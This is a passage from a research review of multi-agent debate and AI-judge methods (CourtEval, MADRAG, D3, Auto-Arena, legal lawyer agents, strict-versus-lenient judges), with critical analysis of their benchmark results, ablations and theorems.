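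One debate in the paper concerned an essay about patience, in which a student described an impatient horse. The defender said the horse's behaviour tested the narrator's patience. The critic replied that the essay described the horse's impatience and had little about how the narrator coped with it. The judge largely accepted the critic's point and gave the essay a 2 for ideas.

Keramati and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa in which a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Unlike rank correlation, it falls when a judge is too harsh on everything. They also removed the debate and the scored examples in turn. Averaging their results over the traits gives these figures:

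| | Essays on patience (4 traits) | Essays on laughter (6 traits) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judge for each trait | 0.288 | 0.450 |
| With debate | 0.288 | 0.507 |
| With scored examples | 0.445 | 0.498 |
| With debate and scored examples | 0.450 | 0.573 |

On the essays about patience, the examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding debate to the examples barely changed average agreement across traits, but it raised agreement on organisation from 0.47 to 0.64 and lowered it on ideas from 0.56 to 0.43. On the essays about laughter, debate and examples helped by similar amounts.

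Keramati and colleagues directly tested one scoring bias, the tendency of AI judges to avoid the top and bottom of the scale. They took 2,474 cases from the essays about patience in which a human rater had given the highest or lowest possible score. Without debate or examples, the judge came within one point of that score 42% of the time. Debate raised this to 58%, scored examples to 75%, and the two together to 80%. Debate alone therefore reduced the bias about half as much as examples alone. For the essays about laughter, debate without examples lowered the figure from 76% to 64%, but there were only 67 such cases.

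None of these comparisons removes the defender alone. The closest test compared different transcripts, and agreement fell almost to zero (0.00 to 0.07 on the essays about patience) when the critic led. Keramati and colleagues label these transcripts "skeptic-only" in one place and "skeptic-first" in another. The judge may have seen only the critic, which would mean the defender is essential, or both sides in the opposite order, which would make the result about who speaks first. Either way, the judge had the scored examples and still did far worse than one that read no debate.

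Longer debates also lowered agreement. When the judge read both sides' arguments, the average fell from 0.24 after one round to 0.05 after two on the essays about patience, and from 0.54 to 0.23 on the essays about laughter. CourtEval, by contrast, improved until the fourth round. This may be because CourtEval's judge revises its score after every round, while MADRAG's judge scores once, at the end of a growing transcript.

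Like CourtEval, MADRAG tends to score too harshly. Keramati and colleagues examined 173 scores that were more than a point away from the human average even though the human raters had roughly agreed. Of these, 146 were too low. Most commonly, in 56 cases, the judge adopted one side's account of the essay, often the critic's, without checking it. For example, it called an essay disorganised although phrases such as "The next day" marked a clear sequence. In another 30 cases, the judge accepted a false claim from the debate. In a further 46, it mistook the placeholders that hide students' names for spelling or capitalisation errors.

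### A defence lawyer against guilty verdicts

The defender's effect is easier to isolate in court cases, where researchers can count errors in both directions. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied models that predict verdicts from the facts of criminal cases. These models predict guilt too often. Jeong and Lee trace the bias to the fact descriptions, which follow the prosecution's account, and to training data in which almost every defendant is guilty.

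Their system uses the same model as both judge and defence lawyer. It has no separate critic because the prosecution's account already contains the case against the defendant. The judge considers three questions in order: whether the act meets the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. At each stage, the judge gives a first view, the lawyer argues for the defendant, and the judge decides again. The judge is instructed to accept only points consistent with the facts. An acquittal at any stage ends the case.

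In one real case, a 76-year-old man attacked the defendant with a knife after a gambling dispute. The defendant pinned him down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, and the man died. The judge first found the force excessive because the attacker no longer had the knife. The lawyer pointed out that the attacker was still struggling and making death threats, and that the defendant had called the police twice and held him only until they came. The judge then accepted self-defence. The lawyer drew attention to facts already in the case that the judge had passed over, which is how a defender is supposed to help.

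Jeong and Lee also ran the system without the lawyer, and again with a general critic in the lawyer's place. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and two sets of cases, CAIL and ELAM, in which the innocent cases are rewritten versions of real ones.

| | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| ELAM, with lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| ELAM, without lawyer | 38.8% | 2.0% |
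| ELAM, general critic instead | 56.4% | 2.0% |
| CAIL, with lawyer | 10.7% | 33.9% |
| CAIL, without lawyer | 27.9% | 37.1% |
| CAIL, general critic instead | 55.7% | 5.7% |

The lawyer reduced both false convictions and false acquittals on CAIL, but on ELAM it mostly exchanged false convictions for false acquittals. It cut convictions of the innocent by 40% and of the guilty by 20%. With equal numbers of innocent and guilty defendants, the share of correct verdicts would still fall from 79.6% to 77.6%, because the judge had convicted nearly all of the guilty and so had many more correct convictions to lose. Jeong and Lee accept this trade because they regard a false conviction as worse than a false acquittal. They describe the lawyer as shifting the judge's threshold rather than improving its reasoning.

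The general critic, which was told to check the judge's reasoning, did worse than having no lawyer. Jeong and Lee think it mostly approved what it read. A second opinion is therefore not enough to counter this bias, and the lawyer seems to help because it is told to argue for the defendant.

Results on real acquittals are less consistent. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean courts, including 2,121 acquittals. With Qwen, a simpler three-stage pipeline without a lawyer convicted 84.5% of the acquitted defendants, and the full system convicted 16.7%. But the full system also acquitted 31.3% of guilty defendants, up from 10.0% with the simpler pipeline. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full system raised the share of acquitted defendants convicted from 36.7% to 46.4%. With two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, that share fell from 77% to 62% and from 59.7% to 58.5%,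 respectively.

The strength of the defence also depends on the wording of its instructions. With Qwen, a milder version of the lawyer left the false conviction rate on the real cases at 58.8%. A lawyer can also push a model too far towards acquittal. When Jeong and Lee added one to a model they had trained on examples of innocence, the model acquitted 99.6% of the guilty defendants in ELAM. It had already learned to look for signs of innocence, and the lawyer gave it more of them. An AI judge that scores answers could react in the same way. Some of Sunkavalli's essay judges were lenient and others severe, so a defender that always argued for the essay might bring a severe judge closer to the human scores but push a lenient one further away.

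## Two answers, each with its own advocate

If each of two competing answers has its own advocate, a one-sided defence should not inflate the scores, because the advocates argue for opposite verdicts and the judge only has to pick the better answer. Each advocate also acts as the other answer's critic and can use its own answer as a benchmark.

### How D3 works

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) describes a system in which language models act as advocates, a judge and an optional jury. The judge reads the question, both answers and the advocates' defences, then scores each side from 1 to 20 on six criteria: relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, reasoning and handling of the opponent's points. The side with the higher total wins. If there is a jury, its members read an anonymised transcript of the debate and vote.

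The sixth criterion applies only to an advocate's argument, since the original answers were not written in reply to anyone. The totals therefore mix the quality of an answer with the quality of its defence. If the same model plays both advocates, their skill should affect both totals about equally, but the answer that is easier to defend isn't always the better one.

D3 has two protocols. In Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation (MORE), several advocates defend each answer in parallel and the judge decides after one round. Their instructions limit them to 100 words and encourage "rhetoric and persuasion". In Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE), each answer has one advocate, who writes up to 80 words per round. The judge scores both sides and gives them feedback. Each advocate then writes the next defence using this feedback and the opponent's last argument. The debate stops when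 the scores settle or the text reaches its length limit.

The judge in SAMRE is instructed to give the advocates feedback that will "lead to more divergent scores in future rounds". A widening gap between the scores is therefore weak evidence that the debate has uncovered a real difference between the answers, because the judge may just be following its instructions.

Harrasse and colleagues report that anonymity and varied roles reduce position bias and length bias. Anonymity seems less likely to remove a judge's preference for its own model family, because the judge still reads the original answers and may favour a familiar style.

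### Agreement with human choices

The main test used MT-Bench and measured how often the system chose the answer that people preferred. An appendix repeats part of the test on 100 questions with Llama 3 70B, an open model, instead of GPT-4-Turbo.

| | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.3% |
| ChatEval (group discussion) | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| D3, parallel defences (MORE) | 85.1% | 73.9% |
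| D3, repeated exchange (SAMRE) | 86.3% | not reported |

With GPT-4-Turbo, both protocols are far ahead of the single judge and of ChatEval. With Llama, MORE's lead over the single judge falls from 12.6 points to 5.6, and its lead over ChatEval falls from 6.9 points to 0.8, a difference that could easily be chance on a test of this size. The results suggest that some gain remains with a weaker model, but nearly all of the advantage over an ordinary group discussion like ChatEval disappears. Harrasse and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the Llama results, that the gains come from the system's design and not from a proprietary judge.

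SAMRE's extra rounds add only 1.2 points to what MORE achieves in one. Most verdicts are settled by the second round, and the score gaps stop changing by the fourth or fifth. The score gap reaches 20 points for coding and 8 to 11 for reasoning and ethics, but stays between 0 and 6 for writing, roleplay and mathematics. The small gap for writing is unsurprising, because two good pieces of writing can be about equally good. The small gap for mathematics is harder to explain, because a debate that exposes an error should produce a large gap when only one answer is right. Perhaps both answers were usually right or both wrong, or perhaps the advocates failed to show the judge where the error was.

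### Was it the debate or the jury?

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Harrasse and colleagues say their ablations isolate the contributions of debate, aggregation and anonymity. In the table comparing juries, one juror without a persona (an assigned character) scores 72.5%, and five jurors score 81.3%.

The first figure is exactly the single judge's score. The one-juror row may contain no debate and just be the single judge under another name, in which case going from one juror to five adds debate and voting together. Or the juror may have read a debate that added nothing to the score, in which case debate is present throughout. Either way, the table can't isolate the effect of debate.

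Voting could produce a jump of this size if the jurors made independent errors. If five such jurors were each right 72.5% of the time, their majority would be right 86.8% of the time. But D3's jurors all run on the same model and mostly agree. In a jury of five personas (an ethics professor, an environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur), pairs of jurors cast the same vote 89.5% of the time on average.

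The rate at which pairs of jurors disagree limits how much voting can improve accuracy. Five jurors choosing between two answers can split only 4–1 or 3–2. In a 4–1 split, 20% of the jurors are in the minority and 40% of pairs disagree. In a 3–2 split, the figures are 40% and 60%. So even if the majority were right every time the jury split, its accuracy could exceed the average juror's by at most two thirds of the disagreement rate. With 10.5% disagreement, the limit is 7 points, which is less than the 8.8-point jump in the ablation. Jurors without personas would probably agree even more often, which would lower the limit.

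The same arithmetic applies to the jury of five personas, which scored 86.1%. Its average member must have been right at least 79.1% of the time, well above the single judge's 72.5%. Something other than voting therefore seems to have helped, so the first reading of the table, in which the lone juror saw no debate, looks more likely. The extra accuracy might come from the debate, the personas or differences in the instructions. Separating these would require giving the same five jurors the two answers with no debate and counting their votes.

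The evidence on personas is better. Harrasse and colleagues drew ten random juries from a pool of 50 personas and ran each on 120 MT-Bench items. (The dataset has only 80 questions, so the items may be separate turns or pairs of answers.) The random juries averaged 85.9%, almost the same as the hand-picked jury, while jurors without personas scored 82.7%. Giving jurors different personas appears to help a little, regardless of which personas are chosen.

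### Two theorems with strong assumptions

Harrasse and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for each protocol. For SAMRE, they prove that as the number of rounds grows, the estimated gap between the two scores concentrates around the true difference in quality, and the chance of ranking the answers wrongly approaches zero. The proof assumes that the expected score gap approaches the true gap, which may not hold for a judge with a scoring bias.

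Suppose the better answer deserves a 7 and the worse one a 6, but the worse one is longer and the judge's length bias adds 2 points to its score in every round. The expected gap, the better answer's score minus the worse one's, is then −1 instead of +1. Suppose also that random noise with a standard deviation of 3 affects the gap independently in each round. Averaging over more rounds of debate reduces the noise but not the bias, so the judge picks the wrong answer more consistently. It picks the better answer 37% of the time after one round, 16% after nine and 2% after 36.

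An advocate might point out the padding and persuade the judge to discount it. The theorem assumes this happens, but it has to be tested by experiment. The stopping rule has a related weakness. A strongly biased judge tends to prefer the same answer in every round, so its scores settle quickly. An earlier version of the paper defined the gap as an absolute difference, which is the same size whichever answer is ahead.

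The argument for MORE is that if each answer has k defences and the best one counts, the expected gap always widens in favour of the better answer. This is false. Suppose answer 1 scores 8 with every defence, while answer 2 scores 4, 6 or 8 with equal probability. Their average scores are 8 and 6, a gap of 2. With three defences each, answer 1 still scores 8. The best of answer 2's three scores is 4 with probability 1/27, 6 with probability 7/27 and 8 with probability 19/27, so its expected value is

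(1 × 4 + 7 × 6 + 19 × 8) / 27 = 7.33.

The expected gap has shrunk from 2 to 0.67, and it keeps shrinking as k grows.

Taking the best of three scores can even reverse the ranking. If answer 2 is equally likely to score 4, 6 or 10, its average is 6.67, below answer 1's 8. But its expected best of three is 8.74, so the worse answer ranks higher.

The proof wrongly assumes that the better answer gains at least as much as the worse one when only the best defence counts. The gain depends on how much an answer's scores vary. A very good answer often scores near the top of the scale already and has little room to improve, while a mediocre answer may have one lucky defence among several weak ones.

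The system may not choose the defence with the highest score, because it has a prompt for merging several defences into a single stronger text. Parallel advocates could still be useful if they raise points that a single advocate would miss, but the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### A better-written single judge

An independent test of SAMRE suggests that the choice of baseline matters a great deal. In *Challenging SAMRE*, Burleigh (2025) suspected that the first version of the SAMRE paper (2024) had compared debate with a badly written single-judge prompt. That prompt required the judge to give its scores before explaining them and to add them up itself, although language models often make arithmetic mistakes. It also included the criterion about answering an opponent's points, even though there was no opponent.

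Burleigh wrote a new prompt in which the judge analyses both answers on each criterion before scoring them, and ordinary code averages the scores. The debate ran for up to four rounds, stopping once the same answer had led twice in a row, and the new single judge ran for the same number of rounds on each question. All three methods used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 300 comparisons from MT-Bench. Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance.

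| | Agreement with people | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge, the paper's prompt | 62.8% | 0.321 |
| SAMRE without a jury | 67.0% | 0.369 |
| Single judge, Burleigh's prompt | 68.4% | 0.411 |

SAMRE and the better single judge differ by about four comparisons out of 300, too few to show that debate is worse. But the debate showed no benefit over one carefully written prompt. Repetition probably contributed little to the single judge's score, because Burleigh set the model to give nearly the same output each time.

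An error in the code Burleigh published weakens the comparison with the paper's own prompt. The prompt contains the word "question" where the question itself should be. The judge therefore compared two answers without knowing what they were answering, and SAMRE's 4.2-point lead over that prompt may have nothing to do with debate. A similar error kept SAMRE's advocates from seeing their own earlier arguments, although they did see the feedback and the opponent's last argument. Settling the result would require correcting both errors and using a larger sample.

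The two versions of the D3 paper also report different baselines. In the 2024 version, GPT-4-Turbo as a single judge agreed with people on MT-Bench 85% of the time, SAMRE with a jury 90%, and SAMRE without one 92%. In the published version, the single judge scores 72.5%, and adding jurors helps. The data or the scoring may have changed in between, but the single judge's score fell by 12.5 points, almost as much as the gain that the published version attributes to D3.

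### Auto-Arena

D3's advocates argue for answers that other models wrote earlier. In *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which aims to rank models, the models being tested argue for themselves, and the debate is part of the test.

One model acts as examiner and writes questions in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and roleplay. Two candidates then debate each question in three rounds:

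1. Candidate A answers the question. Candidate B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question designed to expose a weakness, and A responds.
2. The candidates repeat this with their roles reversed.
3. Each criticises the other's earlier responses and asks another follow-up question, which the other has to answer.

Both candidates see the whole exchange and can plan privately before they speak. The system cuts off any turn that exceeds a length limit, which reduces the advantage of long answers. It also randomises who goes first.

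A committee of five models reads the debate. They are the highest in the current ranking, excluding the two candidates and any model from their families. Each gives a verdict with reasons, reads the others' verdicts and may then change its own. The committee then decides by majority vote. For mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, the best judge first writes a reference answer.

Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of nine models with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation was 91.67%. It was 86.67% when the committee judged only the candidates' first answers, without the debates, and 88.33% with debates but no committee discussion.

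These percentages are less precise than they look. With nine models and no ties, rank correlation is 1 − Σd²/120, where Σd² is the sum of squared rank differences. That sum was therefore 10 for the full system, 16 without debates and 14 without discussion. Swapping two neighbouring models adds 2 to the sum, so removing the debates had the same effect as three such swaps, and removing discussion the same effect as two. A few close results could account for either difference. The full system reached 92.14% with 15 models, which suggests that its overall agreement with people is real, but Zhao and colleagues tested the separate parts on only the nine.

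The lead over other benchmarks is also uncertain. The reported correlation for MT-Bench is 82.86%, which is impossible when ranking nine models without ties, so it probably comes from fewer models.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a candidate can answer the first question well and still lose the debate. They consider this an advantage, because a model that has memorised good answers may struggle with the follow-up questions. But it also makes Auto-Arena less suitable for scoring a particular answer, because a strong model can recover from a poor answer by asking hard questions, and a weak model may not be able to defend a good one.

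### One side has the official answer

Debate-driven question answering uses questions with known answers, so it can show how large this problem can be. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and removed the wrong options. One model received the official answer and defended it. Its opponent was told that the official answer was incorrect and had to propose and defend an alternative.

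The judge sees the question and the debate but doesn't know which answer is official. After each round it can declare a winner or ask for another round, but a debate lasts at least two rounds. If there is no winner after five, the side with the official answer wins by default. Eleven models debated each other in both roles on every question, and GPT-4o judged the resulting 5,500 debates.

The models rank similarly by debates won and by ordinary exam accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.89. DeepSeek V3 won the most debates (759 of its 1,000) and came second in accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second in debates and first in accuracy. GPT-4o both judged and competed, but it did not obviously benefit from judging, since it came third in accuracy and fifth in debates.

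Cao and Zhao then repeated the tournament with four debaters and seven judges. Six judges produced the same ranking, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The seventh, Mistral 7B, gave the four debaters 150, 151, 150 and 149 wins. Each debater had defended the official answer in 150 debates, so the judge had in effect awarded nearly every debate to that side. Cao and Zhao found that Mistral 7B kept failing to give its verdict in the required format, so the system defaulted to a win for the defender. This default can make a judge that doesn't work look like one that always recognises the right answer.

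The main purpose of the method is to detect models that have memorised a test. Cao and Zhao trained Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 82%. Against the untrained version of itself, it won only 46% of debates. That isn't surprising, because the defending side receives the official answer anyway, and the attacking side has to argue against the answer it has memorised. Against DeepSeek V3, its results were as follows:

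| Llama 3.1 8B against DeepSeek V3 | Wins when defending the official answer | Wins when attacking it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the test | 22% | 12% |
| After training on the test | 26% | 6% |

With 50 debates per role, the changes amount to two more wins and three fewer. Memorising the answers evidently didn't help much, but the numbers are too small to show that it did harm.

The first row matters more for AI judges. DeepSeek won 39 of the 50 debates (78%) in which Llama defended the official answer. Having the official answer raised Llama's win rate only from 12% to 22%. Mistral 7B won just 10% of its debates against DeepSeek even when defending the official answer. Some official answers may be wrong, and an alternative may occasionally be as good, but that can't plausibly account for Llama's 39 losses.

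For ranking models, this is roughly the intended result, since the stronger model wins from either side. But a system that scores answers needs the verdict to depend on the answer, regardless of which model defends it. Cao and Zhao acknowledge that judges may reward persuasiveness over correctness, but argue that this risk shrinks as questions get harder, because rhetoric without substance stops working. DeepSeek's record against weaker models on a difficult exam doesn't support that. The judge is also less likely to notice that the more fluent side is wrong when the question is harder.

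## How roles and discussion can add bias

CourtEval scored too severely even with a defender, and its tests couldn't show whether the roles caused this. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of roles directly by comparing a single judge with a pair of judges that discussed each text, one instructed to be strict and the other lenient. After the discussion, the pair's scores were lower than the single judge's and further from the human scores.

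### A strict judge and a lenient judge

The texts were 700 summaries from SummEval and 600 Korean essays that two people had scored for content, organisation and expression. Song and colleagues used six models: GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen 3.5.

The same model usually plays both judges. The strict judge must assume that an essay has flaws and give at most a 3 where it finds no specific evidence of quality. The lenient judge must give at least a 3 unless there is an obvious flaw, but must not invent strengths. They first score the essay independently. Then, for four rounds, each reads the other's latest scores and reasons and decides whether to revise its own. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

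The table includes the main comparison and four variations. RMSE and rank correlation compare the scores with those of human raters. The means for the lenient judge alone are the human means plus the differences the paper reports.

| | Essays: mean | Essays: RMSE | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: mean | Summaries: RMSE | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
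| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict and lenient, with discussion | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral judges, with discussion | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient, numbers hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

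On its own, the strict instruction lowers the average essay score by 0.61 compared with the single judge, but it barely changes the ranking.

Discussion does much less harm when both judges have the same neutral instructions. Their error on summaries is almost the same as the single judge's, and their error on essays rises above the single judge's by only about a third as much as the strict and lenient pair's does. Song and colleagues therefore blame the unequal roles more than the discussion.

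They also considered anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. Hiding the other judge's numbers should have helped if anchoring were the cause, but the error rose on both datasets and the two judges finished further apart (0.39 points instead of 0.18 on essays). The numbers seem to help the judges coordinate. Perhaps a lenient judge that reads only a list of faults can't tell that the strict judge still rates the essay as average.

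Giving the roles to different models didn't solve the problem either. None of the four pairings had a lower error than the best single judge, Gemma 3 27B, whose error on essays was 0.528. The pairs' error depended heavily on which model was strict. With Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and Qwen 3.5 9B as the lenient one, the error on essays was 0.746. With the roles reversed, it was 1.143. Qwen is also much less accurate than Gemma when each plays the strict judge alone, so the pair's errors seem to come from the strict model.

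### How much of the harm comes from discussion

If the judges simply averaged their first scores, the result should be about halfway between the strict judge alone and the lenient judge alone, which is 3.15 for essays and 3.95 for summaries. After discussion, the averages were 2.90 and 3.83, so the lenient judge changed its scores more than the strict one did. Song and colleagues present this as their central finding.

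Discussion seems to add more of the bias than the researchers acknowledge. On essays, the unequal roles explain 0.19 points of the 0.45-point drop from the single judge's average score, and discussion explains 0.25. On summaries, averaging the two roles' scores without discussion would have roughly matched the single judge's average, so the drop came from discussion. Discussion can also make the ranking less accurate. On essays, two neutral judges had a rank correlation 0.053 below the single judge's after discussion, about two thirds of the loss with unequal roles. The loss on summaries was small.

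The strict judge may prevail partly because of how the instructions for revising scores are worded. For essays, they allow the strict judge to raise a score that was too harsh, but require the lenient judge to lower a high score that it gave without evidence. The instructions for summaries are more even, and discussion moved the average score only half as far on that dataset. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Low scores may also be easier to argue for, because a judge can quote a flaw as evidence but can't quote the absence of one.

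The paper probably exaggerates the difference in strength between the two instructions. In the appendix, the lenient judge alone scored 0.09 above the human average on essays and 0.06 below it on summaries, while the strict judge scored 0.75 and 0.61 below it. Song and colleagues conclude that the lenient instruction has only about a tenth of the strict one's effect. But the single judge was already too harsh. Compared with it, the lenient instruction raised scores by 0.23 on essays and 0.29 on summaries, and the strict one lowered them by 0.61 and 0.26, so the two were about equally strong on summaries. This comparison is also imperfect, because the single judge's prompt for summaries already included an instruction to be strict.

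On its own, the lenient judge had the lowest average error on both datasets because its leniency happened to offset the models' severity. But it ranked the texts slightly worse than the single judge.

Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-4o mini, debate between the strict and lenient judges raised the error on essays from 0.518 to 1.207, while with Gemma 3 27B it made no difference. With Qwen 3.5 9B, the two judges started a full point apart and agreed almost completely within two rounds, but the error rose from 0.640 to 1.077. With Gemma 3 4B, the judges never converged, and their average stayed close to the human scores. Agreement between the judges is therefore a poor guide to whether their score is right.

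All six models are small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may be better at resisting a one-sided instruction. The design also has no third party to decide between the judges. In a critic-and-defender protocol, the judge could dismiss the critic's complaints, and the defender wouldn't have to lower a score of its own. The results therefore apply most directly to systems that average scores or seek consensus. But a separate judge would still have to recognise when the critic is too harsh, and CourtEval's severity suggests that judges don't do this reliably.

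### Less stable verdicts after the first exchange

Discussion can make a model's judgments worse even when the model has no strict role. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a protocol in which a judge scores two answers and a critic attacks the verdict. The critic's instructions encourage it to reach a different verdict. The judge then keeps or revises its scores, so it has to act as its own defender. After three rounds, the judge's last verdict counts.

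Ma and colleagues tested nine pairings of four models on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 pairs from CALM-Alignment, a dataset based on human preferences. They changed something about each comparison that shouldn't affect the verdict, then measured how often the verdict stayed the same. The next table shows the average change in this consistency rate after the first exchange with the critic.

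| Change to the comparison | Change in consistency |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | −9.4 points |
| Lengthen the second answer | −8.4 points |
| Say that most people prefer one of the answers | −4.4 points |
| Ask the models to work through the task first | −11.1 points |

Consistency fell in all 72 combinations of pairing, dataset and test. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models in the study, gave the same verdict in both orders for 82% of MT-Bench pairs on its own and for 72% after one exchange with a copy of itself. The second and third rounds didn't reverse the drop. The only significant recovery, in the test with the majority's supposed opinion, was less than one point.

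Some of the drop that Ma and colleagues interpret as amplified bias may be noise. The consistency rate counts every changed verdict, including a switch away from the longer answer. A critic that pushes for a different verdict could change the result from one run to the next even if nothing else changed. The biggest drop was also in the test that asks the models to reason first, and that request doesn't favour either answer. Separating bias from noise would require repeating the same debates with the comparisons unaltered. The results do show that one round of criticism made the verdicts less stable.

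The same study tested a meta-judge, which reads verdicts from two to four models and either selects one or writes its own. On average, it was 1.4 points less consistent than a single judge, compared with 8.3 points for debate, and the order of the answers affected it no more than it affected the single judge. The models that supply the verdicts don't read each other's arguments, so a mistaken model can't persuade the others before the meta-judge sees their verdicts.

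### Why agreement can look like confirmation

Agents built on the same model share its blind spots, and in most debates they also read the same evidence. If two of them make the same mistake, the judge receives two arguments for the same conclusion and may treat the second as independent support.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied this problem with three GPT-5.5 Chat agents that judged whether the supplied evidence supported a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions and unsupported parts, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every relevant name, quantity and relation. Each gave a verdict, read the others' arguments, then gave a second verdict. A fixed rule took the majority verdict and let the skeptic reject the claim only if there was no majority.

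On six datasets with 1,950 examples in total, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it. Two datasets showed a reliable gain, one showed a reliable loss and three were inconclusive. But the single judge was GPT-5 mini, a different model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of debate. On the dataset with the largest gain, the panel did slightly worse than another single judge that used a reasoning model.

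In Ji's analysis of the arguments, the second round added little new content. The median novelty score was 0.068, where 0 means that an argument only repeats what was already there. The agents also tended to make the same mistakes. Across all the datasets, the correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's was 0.86. The skeptic was more independent, and its errors had a correlation of 0.52 with the advocate's.

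A correlation of 0.86 makes agreement almost worthless as evidence. Suppose two agents each give the wrong yes-or-no verdict 20% of the time:

| Correlation between their errors | Chance that a verdict they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6% |
| 0.52 | 15% |
| 0.86 | 19% |

Given the correlation Ji measured between the advocate and the expert, the second one's agreement reduces the chance of a mistake by only about one percentage point. The majority rule makes this worse because these two can outvote the skeptic, whose opinion is the most useful.

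Each item in the hardest dataset combined four claims and counted as supported only if all four were. On this dataset, the skeptic's and advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.98, and the panel accepted fewer than 4% of the fully supported items. Telling one agent to defend the claims was evidently not enough for it to detect support that the model usually missed.

The agents' confidence wouldn't have helped a judge spot the errors. Verdicts stated with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than those stated with 60–70% confidence. Confidence in the second round also correlated much more closely with confidence in the first than with correctness.

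Ji concludes that the panel mostly moves the threshold for accepting a claim and rarely uncovers new evidence. Consistent with this, panels were more likely to reject claims when the skeptic spoke first and to accept them when the advocate did. On a dataset of scientific claims, changing only the speaking order varied accuracy from 73% to 81%, but the spread was 4 points or less on the other five datasets. The discussion did help on one dataset of claims from Wikipedia, where agents that could read the full earlier discussion were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% when Ji hid it.

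### How a small preference can take over

Shared errors are present before the debate starts. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains how discussion can make them larger, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. Suppose a group of identical agents has to choose between two answers. Let m be the group's average choice, which is +1 if everyone picks the first answer, −1 if everyone picks the second and 0 if the group is evenly split. In a simple version, the average in the next round is

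m′ = tanh((Jm + h) / T).

Here h is each agent's own preference for the first answer, J is how strongly the agents follow each other, and T is the amount of randomness. Okawa treats T as the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1.

With h = 0.1, J = 1.5 and T = 1, an agent on its own picks the first answer 55% of the time. When the agents see each other's choices, that share grows to 62% in the second round, 72% in the third and 94% in the seventh. If T is 3 instead, the share never exceeds about 53%. The behaviour changes sharply once J exceeds T in a very large group, but more gradually in groups of the size used in debates.

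Okawa tested this with groups of six identical judges, either all GPT-3.5 or all GPT-4. The judges compared the two models' answers to MT-Bench questions. At low temperatures, the groups settled within one or two rounds on a strong preference for their own model's answers and agreed less with human choices. Higher temperatures weakened both the consensus and the bias.

This doesn't prove that the judges were following each other. At a low temperature, a model gives its favourite answer almost every time, so identical judges would mostly agree even if they never communicated. J also varies between models. Okawa estimated it from debates in which agents had to assign a task to either Jane or John. It was positive for Llama and DeepSeek models but negative for GPT-4.1 models, meaning that the GPT-4.1 models tended to move away from the others' choices.

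### Remedies and their measured effects

The most obvious remedy for a biased debate is to include an agent without the bias. Ma and colleagues tried this with PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers can't affect its verdict. They applied it to an older Qwen model and used that model as the critic. These are the shares of verdicts that stayed the same after swapping the answers, with three rounds of debate in the last two columns:

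| Judge and dataset | Single judge | Critic is a copy of the judge | Critic with PINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, MT-Bench | 79.3% | 64.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, CALM-Alignment | 79.3% | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 81.4% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CALM-Alignment | 82.3% | 69.0% | 78.8% |

The debiased critic prevented most or all of the loss that came with an ordinary critic. Compared with a single judge, though, the benefit was at most 3.8 points, and in one case consistency was lower. PINE may not account for all of the improvement. The critic was an older, weaker model that may have been less persuasive, and a judge that ignores its critic would also give more consistent verdicts. Testing the same Qwen model without PINE would settle this. Adding the debiased model to the meta-judge's pool made little difference, and the meta-judge selected its verdicts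 less often than expected by chance.

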